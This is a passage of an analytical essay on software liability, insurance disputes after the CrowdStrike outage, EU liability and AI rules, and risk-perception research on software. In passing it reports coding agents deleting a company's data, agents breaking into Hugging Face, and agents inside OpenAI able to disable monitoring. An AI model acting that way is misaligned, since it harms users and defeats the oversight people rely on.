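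CrowdStrike has argued that its contract with Delta limits its liability and excludes consequential damages, which are losses that follow from the failure, such as missed ticket sales (ASIS International, an association of security professionals). Its lawyer expects any damages to be at most a few million dollars, according to the Australian radio station 2LT. If the court awarded $5 million, CrowdStrike would pay 1% of Delta's net loss. If Delta proves gross negligence and the limit no longer applies, CrowdStrike could owe a hundred times as much. A software company deciding how much testing to do has to guess which of these outcomes it would face.

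### United's five-million-dollar dispute

United Airlines turned to its insurers. It says it cancelled more than 1,600 flights, stranded over 200,000 passengers and suffered a covered loss of $113.7 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Under its policies, United had to bear the first $50 million itself, and several insurers covered the next $200 million in layers, each paying only once the layer below had run out. United says seven insurers paid and one, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million.

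The dispute is mainly about $20.4 million that United gave to stranded passengers in cash, hotels, meals, transport and travel credits. United says the law required those payments, while Homesite calls them voluntary. Homesite's layer of insurance begins at $95 million of total loss, including the $50 million that United absorbs. Without the passenger payments, United's loss would be $93.2 million, and Homesite would owe nothing.

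Homesite also alleges that United is trying to collect twice, because United had already recovered money from third parties and should have subtracted it from its claim (Romero (2026), in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). If this is true and CrowdStrike was one of those third parties, CrowdStrike may have paid some of the cost through a private settlement, but that is a guess. Mediation failed in April 2026, according to the aviation news site ch-aviation, and Homesite and United sued each other that July.

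Insurance disputes of this kind can last for years. Southwest Airlines was still in court over a 2016 computer failure when a judge sided with it on the meaning of its policy in January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

United's payments come to about $102 per stranded passenger. If each passenger lost ten waking hours worth $20 an hour, their lost time was worth another $40 million in total. Unless the travel credits count as payment for that time, nobody paid for it and United's claim does not include it.

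### What software contracts promise

Software licences usually exclude lost profits and limit other claims, often to the fees the customer has paid, so customers can recover very little after a failure. In November 2026, for example, a Microsoft outage cut many businesses off from email for nearly 24 hours. Business customers can claim a credit of 25%, 50% or 100% of their fee, depending on how long they were without service (Free Press Journal's *Microsoft May Give Business Customers Money For 36-Hour Outage*). They have to apply by 31 December, and the credit comes off future bills.

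Suppose a firm has 20 employees and pays Microsoft $20 a month for each. The largest possible credit is $400. If each employee lost three hours of work worth $40 an hour, the firm lost $2,400, six times the credit, not counting any customers who left.

A small Canadian business, Metus Lykos Debt Law, is testing these limits with a proposed class action. It alleges that Microsoft broke its promise of 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. *Microsoft Hit With Lawsuit in Canada Over Global Outage* (Percival, 2026) reports that the suit seeks lost revenue and wages for idle staff. The lawyers argue that Canadian consumer law may override some of the limits in the contract, but no court has yet ruled on that argument or on whether the case can proceed as a class action. Their estimate of more than C$100 million in damage across Canada is a hypothetical calculation,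 not a count of losses.

Microsoft said AI had no part in the outage. It traced the failure to a defect that entered its network during a July upgrade and went unnoticed until traffic patterns changed in November.

Coding agents can lengthen the chain of contracts. After the PocketOS deletion, a rental firm could claim against PocketOS, PocketOS against Cursor or Railway, and Cursor against Anthropic, which made the model. If each contract limited claims to the fees paid, Cursor, Railway and Anthropic would bear hardly any of the loss.

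### Insurance can move a cost without returning it

United's insurers covered part of its loss, but their payments cost CrowdStrike nothing. An insurer that has paid a customer can often sue the supplier in the customer's place, but a contract that limits the customer's claim usually limits the insurer's too.

Liability insurance works differently because it pays claims against whoever caused the harm. If the firm in the worked example were liable for all the damage and insured against it, an insurer that set premiums by risk would charge about $21,000 less for reviewed work, and the firm would buy the $5,000 review. The insurer would need to know whether the review took place. If the premium were the same either way, insurance would remove even the firm's original reason to be careful.

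Insurance policies also leave out many outages. Cyber insurance covers accidental failures only if the policy lists "systems failure" as a cause of loss, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. For failures at an outside supplier, insurers commonly pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours (Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*). These insurers would pay nothing in the earlier example, where ten million people each lost half an hour.

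Howard reports estimates for the Microsoft outage ranging from under $100 million, which the risk analysts at CyberCube thought most likely, to $700 million, from the insurance broker Acrisure. CyberCube expected few claims because customers mainly reported inconvenience and lost productivity, and had other ways to work. Someone still bore the losses that were too minor or too brief to insure.

American insurers can also exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability cover, using clauses that Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for them, introduced in January 2026. An exclusion gives a large company more reason to supervise its agents, since it would have to pay any claims itself. A small company might be unable to pay. If it has $300,000 and causes $4 million of harm, the people it harmed will recover at most $300,000, so the company risks only that amount by skipping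 a review.

### The case that businesses already price the harm

Many economists would say that the legal limits matter less than they seem to. If a supplier and its customer can bargain easily, they can divide the risk in whatever way suits both, an argument associated with the economist Ronald Coase. A customer can accept a low limit on liability in return for a lower price, pay more for a higher limit, or buy insurance. Airlines have lawyers to advise them on such terms, and eight insurers had examined United's risk. On this view, Delta agreed to the limit in its contract, and the price reflected it.

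Customers can also prepare for failures in ways that suppliers cannot. United was fully back online by the morning of 22 July 2024, three days after the update, according to Homesite's complaint. Delta's cancellations affected about 1.3 million people over five days. If CrowdStrike had to repay every customer in full, an airline would have less reason to keep spare systems and practise recovering from an outage.

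A supplier that fails its customers may also lose them or have to offer them better terms. After the outage, the Society of Actuaries expected some companies to leave CrowdStrike and many others to stay at a discounted price. CrowdStrike later reported keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers. Customers may have forgiven too easily, or they may still have thought the product was worth its price despite the risk. Changing security software on thousands of computers is also expensive, so some may have stayed with a supplier they no longer trusted.

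This case is convincing for large businesses. Contracts don't have to return the whole loss to the firm, because bearing part of it can be enough to justify a cheap precaution. Suppose that $3 million of the $4 million loss in the worked example falls on business customers, and that discounts, settlements and lost customers shift a third of that back to the firm. The firm would then bear $1 million, more than the $800,000 that would make the review worthwhile.

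It is less convincing for small customers, who usually have to accept a supplier's standard terms. Customers also have trouble judging how safe a program is before they buy it. Anderson and Moore compare security software to the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay extra for one, so sellers have little reason to offer good cars. The problem may be worse when agents write the code, because a customer can't tell from the finished product whether anyone read the code.

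Bargaining cannot help travellers, emergency callers and other third parties, because they have no contract with the supplier. The supplier may still protect them if harming them would embarrass an important customer, but only when someone can trace the harm to the supplier.

### Fines and the suit against OpenAI

A regulator can make a company pay for small losses that nobody would sue over. According to United's complaint, the US Department of Transportation told the airline to look after its stranded passengers and warned of penalties of $75,000 per violation. The penalties would have totaled $120 million at one violation per cancelled flight, or $15 billion at one per passenger. United has a reason to stress this threat, since it needs to show that its payments were compulsory. If the threat did prompt the payments, it got passengers $20.4 million that they could not easily have won in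 court.

That pressure fell on the airline, though, and affected CrowdStrike only to the extent that United could recover its costs from the company. Pressure can also fade. *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (iTnews) reports that the US government has closed its investigation into Delta's response to the outage.

California is trying a different approach. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the agents that broke into Hugging Face, an attack the state calls "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state's two main arguments are that OpenAI deceived the public about how safe its models were and that its practices are a public nuisance (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A public nuisance is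 usually an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as polluting a river or blocking a road.

A public nuisance claim avoids some of the obstacles that individual victims face. The state is suing on behalf of everyone, so it does not have to find each person who lost something or add up their losses. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. These remedies would matter because the known damage, which includes Hugging Face's replaced keys and forensic specialists, was tiny compared with the harm that Bonta says a similar attack could do to critical infrastructure.

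Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends. A California appeals court ruled in 2017 that paint companies had to help pay for removing lead paint from homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that public nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled.

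The suit could also discourage openness, because part of Bonta's case rests on OpenAI's own publications, including its report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so publishing less would carry legal risk too. But another company could reasonably conclude that looking hard for such problems and writing about them creates evidence for a future lawsuit.

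### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union has changed its law on compensation. Under strict liability, a victim must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. European countries have applied this rule to defective products since 1985, but it was unclear how far it covered software. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software sold on its own, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The revised rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

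Under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), only individuals can claim compensation, not companies, and a manufacturer cannot use a contract to avoid paying it. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. It leaves out pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination.

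Applied to harms like those in earlier sections, and assuming that the software was new enough, the rules would work roughly as follows.

| Harm | Can the victim claim from the software's maker under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Someone dies after a faulty router loses an emergency call | Their family can, if the defect caused the death |
| A coding agent erases family photographs | Probably, if the agent was defective |
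| A payroll program underpays a worker | No, the loss is purely economic |
| A web page shows a patient's letter to a stranger | No, unless it leads to a recognised psychological injury |
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No, the data are professional |
| An airline's computers crash and strand a traveller | No, the loss is purely economic |

The directive therefore helps most with the rarest and most serious harms. The underpaid worker, the patient and the traveller still need some other law, because their losses are diffuse or hard to quantify.

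The directive makes cases easier for victims to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once a victim has made a plausible claim. It can also presume a defect if the company withholds that evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke mandatory safety rules. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. This could matter for software that an agent wrote and no person fully understands. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

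Another defence, which may matter more for AI, lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An AI company might use this defence for an agent's unexpected behaviour, though each published incident makes the argument harder. Countries can exclude the defence. Finland's draft law leaves it out, while Germany's and Sweden's keep it, according to the law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

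Free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity is also exempt. A volunteer who publishes a component for reading files would owe nothing if it dropped the last line of a file. A company that sold a router containing the component could still be liable, which puts the cost on the party better able to test the whole product.

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Jones Day reports that by June only Hungary had done so, and ten others had published drafts. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

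Software released before the deadline stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification afterwards can bring it under the new ones. Firms that use agents to rewrite old products may therefore take on the new liability sooner than they expect. Jones Day says insurers are already pricing this risk into their premiums and setting stricter conditions for cover, which will give some manufacturers a reason to take more care before anyone brings a claim.

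## What does risk perception theory predict about software?

Governments are more likely to write rules for the losses that Europe's new liability law leaves out if voters demand such rules. Psychologists have found that this demand depends heavily on how a hazard feels and only partly on how much harm it does. Their work predicts that people will ask for few rules on software while its failures seem ordinary, and for many after one alarming accident. Surveys of digital hazards support parts of this prediction. They also show that people consider criminal hackers very dangerous, even though hackers often exploit the same flaws that people call bugs.

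### Eighty-one hazards on one map

The psychometric paradigm is a method for studying risk perception in which people rate many hazards on the same list of qualities and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues used it to study how members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, saw 30 activities and technologies. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) describes a larger version with 81 hazards and 18 qualities.

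1. Each person scores each hazard on each quality, often from 1 to 7. On one scale, for example, 1 means that people take on the risk voluntarily and 7 means that they do not.
2. The researchers average the scores across people.
3. They check which qualities go together. People who call a hazard voluntary, for instance, also tend to call it controllable.
4. A statistical technique called factor analysis then replaces each group of related qualities with a single combined score, or factor.

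Two factors, dread risk and unknown risk, accounted for most of the pattern. Dread risk is high for hazards that people feel are uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Unknown risk is high for hazards that seem new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood. Nuclear reactors and radioactive waste were high on both factors, and bicycles, cars and power mowers were low on both. People dreaded nerve gas and dams but thought they understood them. They did not dread microwave ovens and antibiotics, which seemed poorly understood.

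Dread matters most for policy. The higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier people think it is and the more they want its risk reduced, including by strict regulation. Experts' ratings of risk mostly track how many people a hazard kills each year. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that laypeople can estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but don't use "risk" to mean only deaths.

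### Where a software failure would go

The table assesses three software failures on six of the qualities. The first three rows belong to dread and the last three to unknown risk. The answers are informed guesses, because the surveys did not include these cases.

| Quality | A payroll program drops hours | An outage blocks emergency calls | An intruder copies patients' letters |
|---|---|---|---|
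| Can it kill? | Hardly ever | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Can the people exposed control it? | Slightly, by checking payslips | No | No |
| Did they choose the risk? | No | No | No |
| Can they see it happening? | Rarely | Yes, when a call fails | No |
| Is the harm delayed? | No, though they notice it late | No | Often, perhaps by years |
| Is it a new kind of risk? | No | No | Not very |

Payroll errors hardly ever kill anyone, and few people would be horrified by the thought of one. But the workers did not choose the software and have little control over it, which should raise their dread. The prediction of low dread therefore assumes that the rarity of deaths and horror outweighs the lack of choice and control.

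That assumption has some support. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans in 2013. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, they report that only gut dread and the chance that an accident would be fatal clearly went with perceived risk in the original study. In their own data, hazards seemed less risky when they scored higher on unknown risk, a factor that combined poor knowledge, newness, delay and non-fatal consequences. A harm that people notice late and that kills nobody, like the missing pay, would therefore probably not worry them much.

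A hazard's place on the map also depends on what people believe about it. Someone who thinks of software as an app they downloaded will rate it as voluntary and controllable. This is largely true for the developer, who chose the agent, can stop it and can undo most of its changes. The theory therefore predicts less dread among the people who decide how closely to watch an agent than among the third parties it could harm.

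Software would probably still rank low if regulators ignored the public and listened to experts who count deaths. Ransomware caused an estimated few dozen deaths among Medicare patients over six years, fewer than American roads cause in a day. An outage that takes half an hour from each of millions of people adds no deaths to the experts' count, and the public doesn't dread that kind of harm either.

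### Risky without being dreadful

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025), 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT jobs, rated seven digital threats. They gave stolen passwords, identity theft and malware risk scores near the top of the seven-point scale, but only moderate dread scores.

This supports only part of the prediction. The threats did not arouse great dread, but people saw them as riskier than the theory would predict from that level of dread. "Moderate" is also debatable, because the researchers' map puts most of these threats on its high-dread side.

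The way the researchers calculated the dread score helps explain the result. They averaged ratings of how uncontrollable, widespread, terrifying, fatal and involuntary a threat seemed. Suppose someone rates password theft 5 for uncontrollable, 7 for widespread, 4 for terrifying, 1 for fatal and 6 for involuntary. The average is 4.6, which looks moderate, although the person thinks password theft threatens almost everyone and nobody chooses it. If the person had rated it 7 for fatal, the average would be 5.8. A threat that kills nobody can therefore hardly reach the top of the scale, however much damage it does.

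Carbone and colleagues also asked the workers to compare their own risk with that of people of the same age and IT skill. Both groups thought they were safer than their peers, and IT workers thought so more strongly, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Their skill cannot easily justify that belief, because the question compared them with equally skilled people. IT workers did take more precautions, such as checking where a link led before clicking, but more optimistic workers took slightly fewer after the researchers adjusted for expertise and other factors. The finding may carry over to developers who supervise agents, but the workers were rating danger to themselves, and developers who build software for others mostly put other people at risk.

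Students in Britain and the United States gave similar answers when van Schaik, Jeske and colleagues (2017) asked 436 of them to rate 16 online threats for *Risk perceptions of cyber-security and precautionary behaviour*. They rated identity theft the riskiest and cookies, the small files websites use to recognise visitors, among the least risky, but the differences between threats were small. They saw more risk in threats that seemed severe, involuntary and able to harm many people at once.

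Dread did not add to perceived risk once severity and catastrophic potential were taken into account, and its effect turned slightly negative. Perceived risk may therefore depend less on dread than on beliefs about how bad the consequences would be. The belief that software errors are low stakes is one of these, and better information could correct it more easily than it could change a feeling.

*Laypeople's and Experts' Risk Perception of Cloud Computing Services* (Elena and Johnson, 2015) surveyed 81 laypeople and 37 experts in the UK about ten cloud services, which store data or run programs on a supplier's computers. The laypeople rated most of the services as slightly riskier than the experts did. Dread also predicted perceived risk in this study, but the dread score included how likely people thought a security incident was and how bad its effects would be. That is close to the ordinary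 definition of risk, so the researchers had partly built the link into their measure.

Perceived risk is also a weak predictor of what people do. In the student survey, perceptions explained only about 3–4% of the variation in how often people used anti-virus and anti-spyware software. Wu and colleagues similarly found that developers' worries about agents had little connection with the safeguards they used.

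### The same flaw as a bug and as a crime

Almost all the threats in the Italian and student surveys involve a criminal. ESET's *Survey finds Americans view “criminal hacking” as top technology risk* (2017) is more useful here because it also covers failures that don't involve a criminal. ESET, which sells security software, asked over 700 American adults to rate the risk that each of 15 hazards posed to "human health, safety, or prosperity", from 0 (none) to 7 (very high).

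| Hazard | Average score | Share who rated it high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals hacking into computer systems | 5.41 | 54.6% |
| Theft or exposure of private data | 5.22 | 48.9% |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 4.92 | 42.8% |
| Nuclear power | 4.47 | 35.6% |
| Corporate computer network failures | 4.34 | 25.9% |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.47 | 17.3% |
| Medical X-rays | 3.00 | 7.3% |

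Hacking ranked first of the 15 risks, ahead of air pollution and hazardous waste. Network failures ranked eleventh, and only half as many people rated them as a high risk. ESET's researchers were so surprised that they ran the survey again and got the same results.

Three things limit what we can conclude from the gap. The survey ran weeks after WannaCry and NotPetya, two malware outbreaks that made headlines worldwide. The phrase "corporate computer network failures" also implies that the company is the victim, and a question about failed emergency calls or missing wages might have scored higher. Finally, "exposure of private data" came fourth even though data can be exposed by accident, so people seem to care about what they lose as well as who caused it.

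Still, people probably see a bug and a hacker as different hazards, even when they have the same cause. A clinic's web page might lack the line of code that stops one patient from opening another's letters. The local paper might describe a glitch if a patient stumbles on the flaw and reports it, but it will describe a cyberattack if a stranger uses the flaw to copy every letter. Bugs and attacks overlap only partly, though, because many attacks need no flaw in the code.

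An older finding suggests why people might separate the two. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people which hazards seemed alike, without giving them a list of qualities. People grouped homicide with war and terrorism, even though its ratings on the usual qualities were very different. Johnson and Tversky suggested that people respond to a new risk according to what it resembles. For example, after someone poisoned packets of the painkiller Tylenol, people seemed to fear other nonprescription medicines, but not foods that would have been just as easy to poison.

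By the same reasoning, people may see hacking as similar to burglary and a bug as similar to a broken washing machine, and so want the police to catch the hacker or someone to fix the bug. Neither reaction leads naturally to a rule that whoever writes the software should check who can open which letter, although that rule would prevent both the glitch and the attack.

A survey could test this cheaply. Half the participants would read that a curious patient had found the flaw in the clinic's software, and half that a hacker had, with the same number of letters exposed in both versions. All participants would then say whether the government should tighten rules for the clinic, the software's maker or neither. Any difference between the groups' answers would come from who found the flaw, since the flaw itself would be the same.

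### An accident that killed nobody

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancer deaths. Yet regulators imposed stricter rules on the whole industry, operators around the world ran their reactors less, and public opposition to nuclear power grew. Slovic and colleagues argue that people took the accident as a signal that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it, and that worse could follow.

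A signal event is an accident whose effect on opinion and rules far exceeds its direct damage. To find out what makes an accident a signal, Slovic and colleagues first had 21 women judge ten invented accidents that varied in how many people died and how much they revealed about future danger. A bus skidding on ice reveals little because everyone knows ice is slippery, but a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car model reveals a possible danger in every car of that model.

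The number of deaths determined how much suffering the women thought an accident caused. But the death toll was unrelated to how worried they would be, how widely they thought the news should spread, or how much they would spend to prevent another accident. Those depended on how much the accident revealed.

Next, 78 students rated 30 hazards by how strongly an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning to society. Their ratings correlated with the hazards' positions on the map, at 0.58 for dread, 0.71 for unknown risk and 0.92 for the two combined. So a small accident alarms people most when they both dread the technology and feel that nobody understands it.

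Almost every software failure is in fact like the faulty steering. Each copy of a program contains the same flaw, so one worker's missing hours are a warning about every employer who uses the same payroll system. But a failure alarms people only if they see it as a warning. People who think computers just go wrong now and then will treat the missing hours like a skid on ice.

### Neglect, then a sudden reaction

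Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, explain how such perceptions spread. News of a hazard passes from scientists and government agencies through journalists and campaigners to friends and neighbours. At each step, people can strengthen or weaken the signal. Heavy coverage, disputes between experts, dramatic stories, and images that people already fear all strengthen it.

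The weakening of perceived risk gets less attention, but it applies to more software failures. Kasperson and colleagues' examples are smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. People mostly didn't take these dangers seriously at the time, though all three were well documented.

The payroll error would fade in the same way. A worker who notices a missing hour may assume they wrote it down wrong. If they complain, the employer pays what it owes and considers the matter closed. If the software company hears of the complaint, it fixes the code without announcing it. No journalist learns that the same thing happened to thousands of others. A failed emergency call is different because it leaves a grieving family and a minister who has to answer questions.

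The theory therefore predicts neglect, possibly for years, followed by a sudden reaction to an event that happens to be deadly, vivid or strange. The reaction may not fit the danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of a contaminated soft cheese, rival French cheesemakers were pleased until worldwide sales of that cheese, from every producer, fell by more than a quarter. A software scandal could similarly lead to rules that make people install rushed updates, or it could hurt careful companies along with careless ones.

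This account is weak because it can explain any outcome afterwards. A researcher can say that people amplified the signal if an outage leads to new rules, or weakened it if nothing changes. Kasperson and colleagues call their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and leave open whether it can predict how the public will react to a new risk. The 78 students' ratings suggest a fairer test, in which researchers measure how alarming an accident would be before it happens and compare the ratings with what follows.

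### How far to trust the map

Slovic and colleagues conclude that there is "no universal cognitive map", because different methods produce different maps. Their clearest results come from group averages, and the relations were much weaker when they looked at 95 people individually. People who dreaded a hazard more than others did also thought it riskier, but the correlation was 0.20 or higher for only 13 of the 30 hazards. Slovic and colleagues call this "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals.

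They also report their critics' objections. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that individual ratings miss the social processes that decide which risks a society fears. That objection matters for software because the underpaid workers have no organisation that speaks for them as victims of a bug, whereas opponents of nuclear power had many. Two other critics, Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas, argued more cynically that disputes about risk are often really about who gets to decide and who bears the harm, and that the ratings distract from that.

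Fox-Glassman and Weber's replication casts doubt on the link that matters most here, between how risky people think a hazard is and how much they want its risk reduced. People ranked the 30 hazards by risk in nearly the same order as in 1978, and two factors still explained most of the ratings. But the correlations between perceived risk and desired risk reduction fell from between 0.66 and 0.75 in 1978 to 0.19 and 0.25 in 2013, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item on the list but said, on average, that the current level of risk from handguns was about right.

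The replication had no direct question about regulation, although its instructions gave legislation as an example of what to do about an unacceptable risk. The participants who had rated risks wanted skiing to be about 12 times safer, which suggests that a few extreme replies or misunderstandings distorted the averages. With only 30 hazards, a measured correlation of 0.25 could reflect a true one as high as about 0.56. That is still below the figures from 1978, so the link between fearing a hazard and wanting something done about it is probably weaker than the original work implied. This may be partly because governments had already acted on many of these hazards, so people could find one dangerous and still think the existing rules were enough. Ordinary software has far fewer such rules.

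### Nobody has rated coding agents

No one seems to have published a study in which people rate coding agents on these qualities. In the closest psychometric study of developers, *Analyzing and Calibrating Risk Assessment by Software Developers* (2022), developers rated risks on nine qualities, and their answers again reduced to two factors, dread and unknown risk. That study predates coding agents. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) is a qualitative study of people who build products with AI agents. It found that their awareness of risks depended on their own judgement, their experience with older AI systems and what their organisation happened to know. Wu and colleagues measured how worried users were about agents, but not how dreadful or unfamiliar agents seem to the public.

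The Italian survey offers a hint, as it included generative AI among its seven threats. Participants rated it the least familiar threat and one of the two least risky, and it ranked high on both dread and unknown risk on the map. The description they read mentioned chatbots and image generators, but not agents that act. If people see coding agents the same way, agents are in the part of the map where small accidents alarm people most, even though few people worry about them yet.

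People could then react very differently to a failure depending on what they think caused it, because they are used to bugs but not to an AI that acts by itself. The Swedish television season is a mild example, since a failed backup became an international story after a newspaper blamed an AI agent. The reaction to the payroll error might change as much if people learned that an agent had written the faulty line, although the workers would have lost the same pay either way.

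## Is software under-regulated, and is risk perception the reason?

Software is probably under-regulated in places. Some cheap precautions look well worth their cost, but the rules don't require them for much ordinary software. Nobody has the measurements to show that software as a whole is under-regulated. Risk perception helps explain why the strictest rules cover software that can kill. It doesn't explain as well why an alarming incident in July 2026 had led to several bills but no US federal law by December.

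### What would count as evidence

An industry is under-regulated when no rule requires further precautions that would cost less than the harm they prevent. To show this, a researcher needs to identify a specific precaution, compare its cost to everyone who would have to take it with the harm it would prevent, and prove that no rule already requires it.

The payroll program that drops the last entry of some files loses 26,000 of workers' entries a year, or $780,000 if each is worth $30. Checking that the program processed as many entries as it received might cost $500. These figures don't settle whether a rule is justified, because the $500 covers only the check that turned out to be missing. Before the error, the company would have had to choose among hundreds of possible checks. A rule would have to require every maker of payroll software, including those whose programs have no such fault,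 to do something more general, such as testing with unusual files.

The CrowdStrike outage raises the same problem on a larger scale. It cost the largest US companies about $5.4 billion, and sending the update to a few computers first would probably have prevented most of the damage. If a law required such staged releases from 1,000 makers of widely installed software, at $1 million a year each, it would cost $1 billion a year and would have to prevent an outage of that size about every five years to pay for itself. At $50,000 each, preventing one a century would be enough. Nobody seems to have measured the actual cost. The calculation also leaves out the harm from delayed security updates.

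Some harms happened even though rules already covered them. Australia's regulator alleges that Optus broke two legal obligations when emergency calls failed. A clinic whose web page shows patients' letters to strangers has probably broken data protection law in Europe or health privacy law in the United States, since both require reasonable security. Regulators rarely look at such a page until after a leak, so stricter enforcement might help more than another rule.

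The evidence is best for the easiest precautions with coding agents, such as asking for secure code or having agents review their own work. Both helped in tests, and they take so little effort that they would be worthwhile even if they prevented only a little harm. No general rule requires them. Such a rule would be hard to enforce because an inspector can't easily see what a developer typed, and it might change little if many developers already ask for secure code. Regulators could more easily enforce a rule about the result, such as a required test of whether one user can open another's records.

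### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

The strictest preventive rules cover software that can injure people. In aviation, authorities in the United States and Europe accept a standard called DO-178C, which sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. If a failure could bring down the aircraft, the maker has to meet 71 objectives for planning, testing and documentation. Software whose failure would not affect safety has no objectives to meet. The standard allows coding agents, and a company has to prove that an agent is reliable only if it wants to skip the usual checks on the agent's code.

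The level still depends on someone's judgement of the stakes. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's flight-control software as less than catastrophic. That rating allowed the software to rely on a single sensor, and two crashes followed.

Makers of most medical devices that could seriously harm a patient need a regulator's permission to sell them. In the United States, makers of connected devices must also submit a plan for fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. But since 2016, US law has excluded most software that only stores and displays patients' records from medical device regulation. The records system and security software on a hospital's computers usually don't need permission, although a failure of either can delay treatment. European authorities approve new car models, including their cybersecurity, before sale. American carmakers certify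 their own cars, and the regulator can order a recall later.

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems, not software in general, and sorts them by use. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs independent checks, such as many medical devices. It is also generally high-risk if its maker intends it for certain uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
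- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit
- law enforcement
- migration
- courts and elections

Makers of high-risk systems have to manage their risks, keep logs and make it possible for people to oversee them.

The European Commission can add uses to the list if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. It has to consider how severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether they could undo it, which is close to the definition of stakes used here. But it can add uses only within the eight areas, and software development is not one of them. A use would also not qualify just because it loses people time or money.

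Writing code therefore does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk. The payroll program is outside the Act even if an agent wrote every line, because it contains no AI. If a developer used the same agent to build an AI system that screens job applicants, that system would normally be high-risk.

The Act affects agents mainly through the models they run on. Since August 2025, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards companies would follow were not ready.

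The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more software. It applies to most devices and programs sold in the EU that connect to a network or another device, except those with their own rules, such as aircraft, cars and medical devices. From 11 December 2027, makers will have to assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, list their products' components, and fix flaws, normally for at least five years. Most makers can check their own compliance, but makers of some products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessor.

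One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, give more detail within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports could eventually supply some of the missing evidence about harm, although the authorities don't have to publish them and makers don't have to say whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty code.

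The Act sets the same requirements for code written by people and code written by agents, and it does not require a person to read either. An agent that users install would normally be a product under the Act, so its maker would have to keep it secure. The Act exempts open-source software supplied without any commercial activity. It also excludes most services that run only on the supplier's computers, though some of these fall under other EU security rules.

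The Act is mainly about attacks. It could require a fix for a phone app that lets one patient open another's letters, but it hardly covers a payroll program that drops an entry or a router that loses its backup path, because those faults don't give an attacker anything to use.

Under Europe's new liability rules, breaking the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act may also trigger a presumption that a product is defective, according to *Software, digital products and AI* by the law firm Wolf Theiss.

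The United States has no equivalent law for ordinary software. From 2022 the White House required companies selling software to federal agencies to declare that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 it withdrew the requirement as burdensome and let each agency decide what to ask for. Neither policy set special conditions for code written by AI agents.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. By the earlier estimate, an outage that took half an hour from each of ten million people would do about $100 million of harm. That is far below the $1 billion threshold,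 and lost time is not property damage.

### Why the rules stop where they do

One explanation is that regulation depends more on how much people dread a risk than on the total harm it causes. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's broadest software law, fits this well. It deals with attacks but leaves most ordinary bugs alone, and Americans in ESET's survey saw far more risk in criminal hacking than in network failures. California's threshold also fits, since it picks out the large, sudden disasters that people dread.

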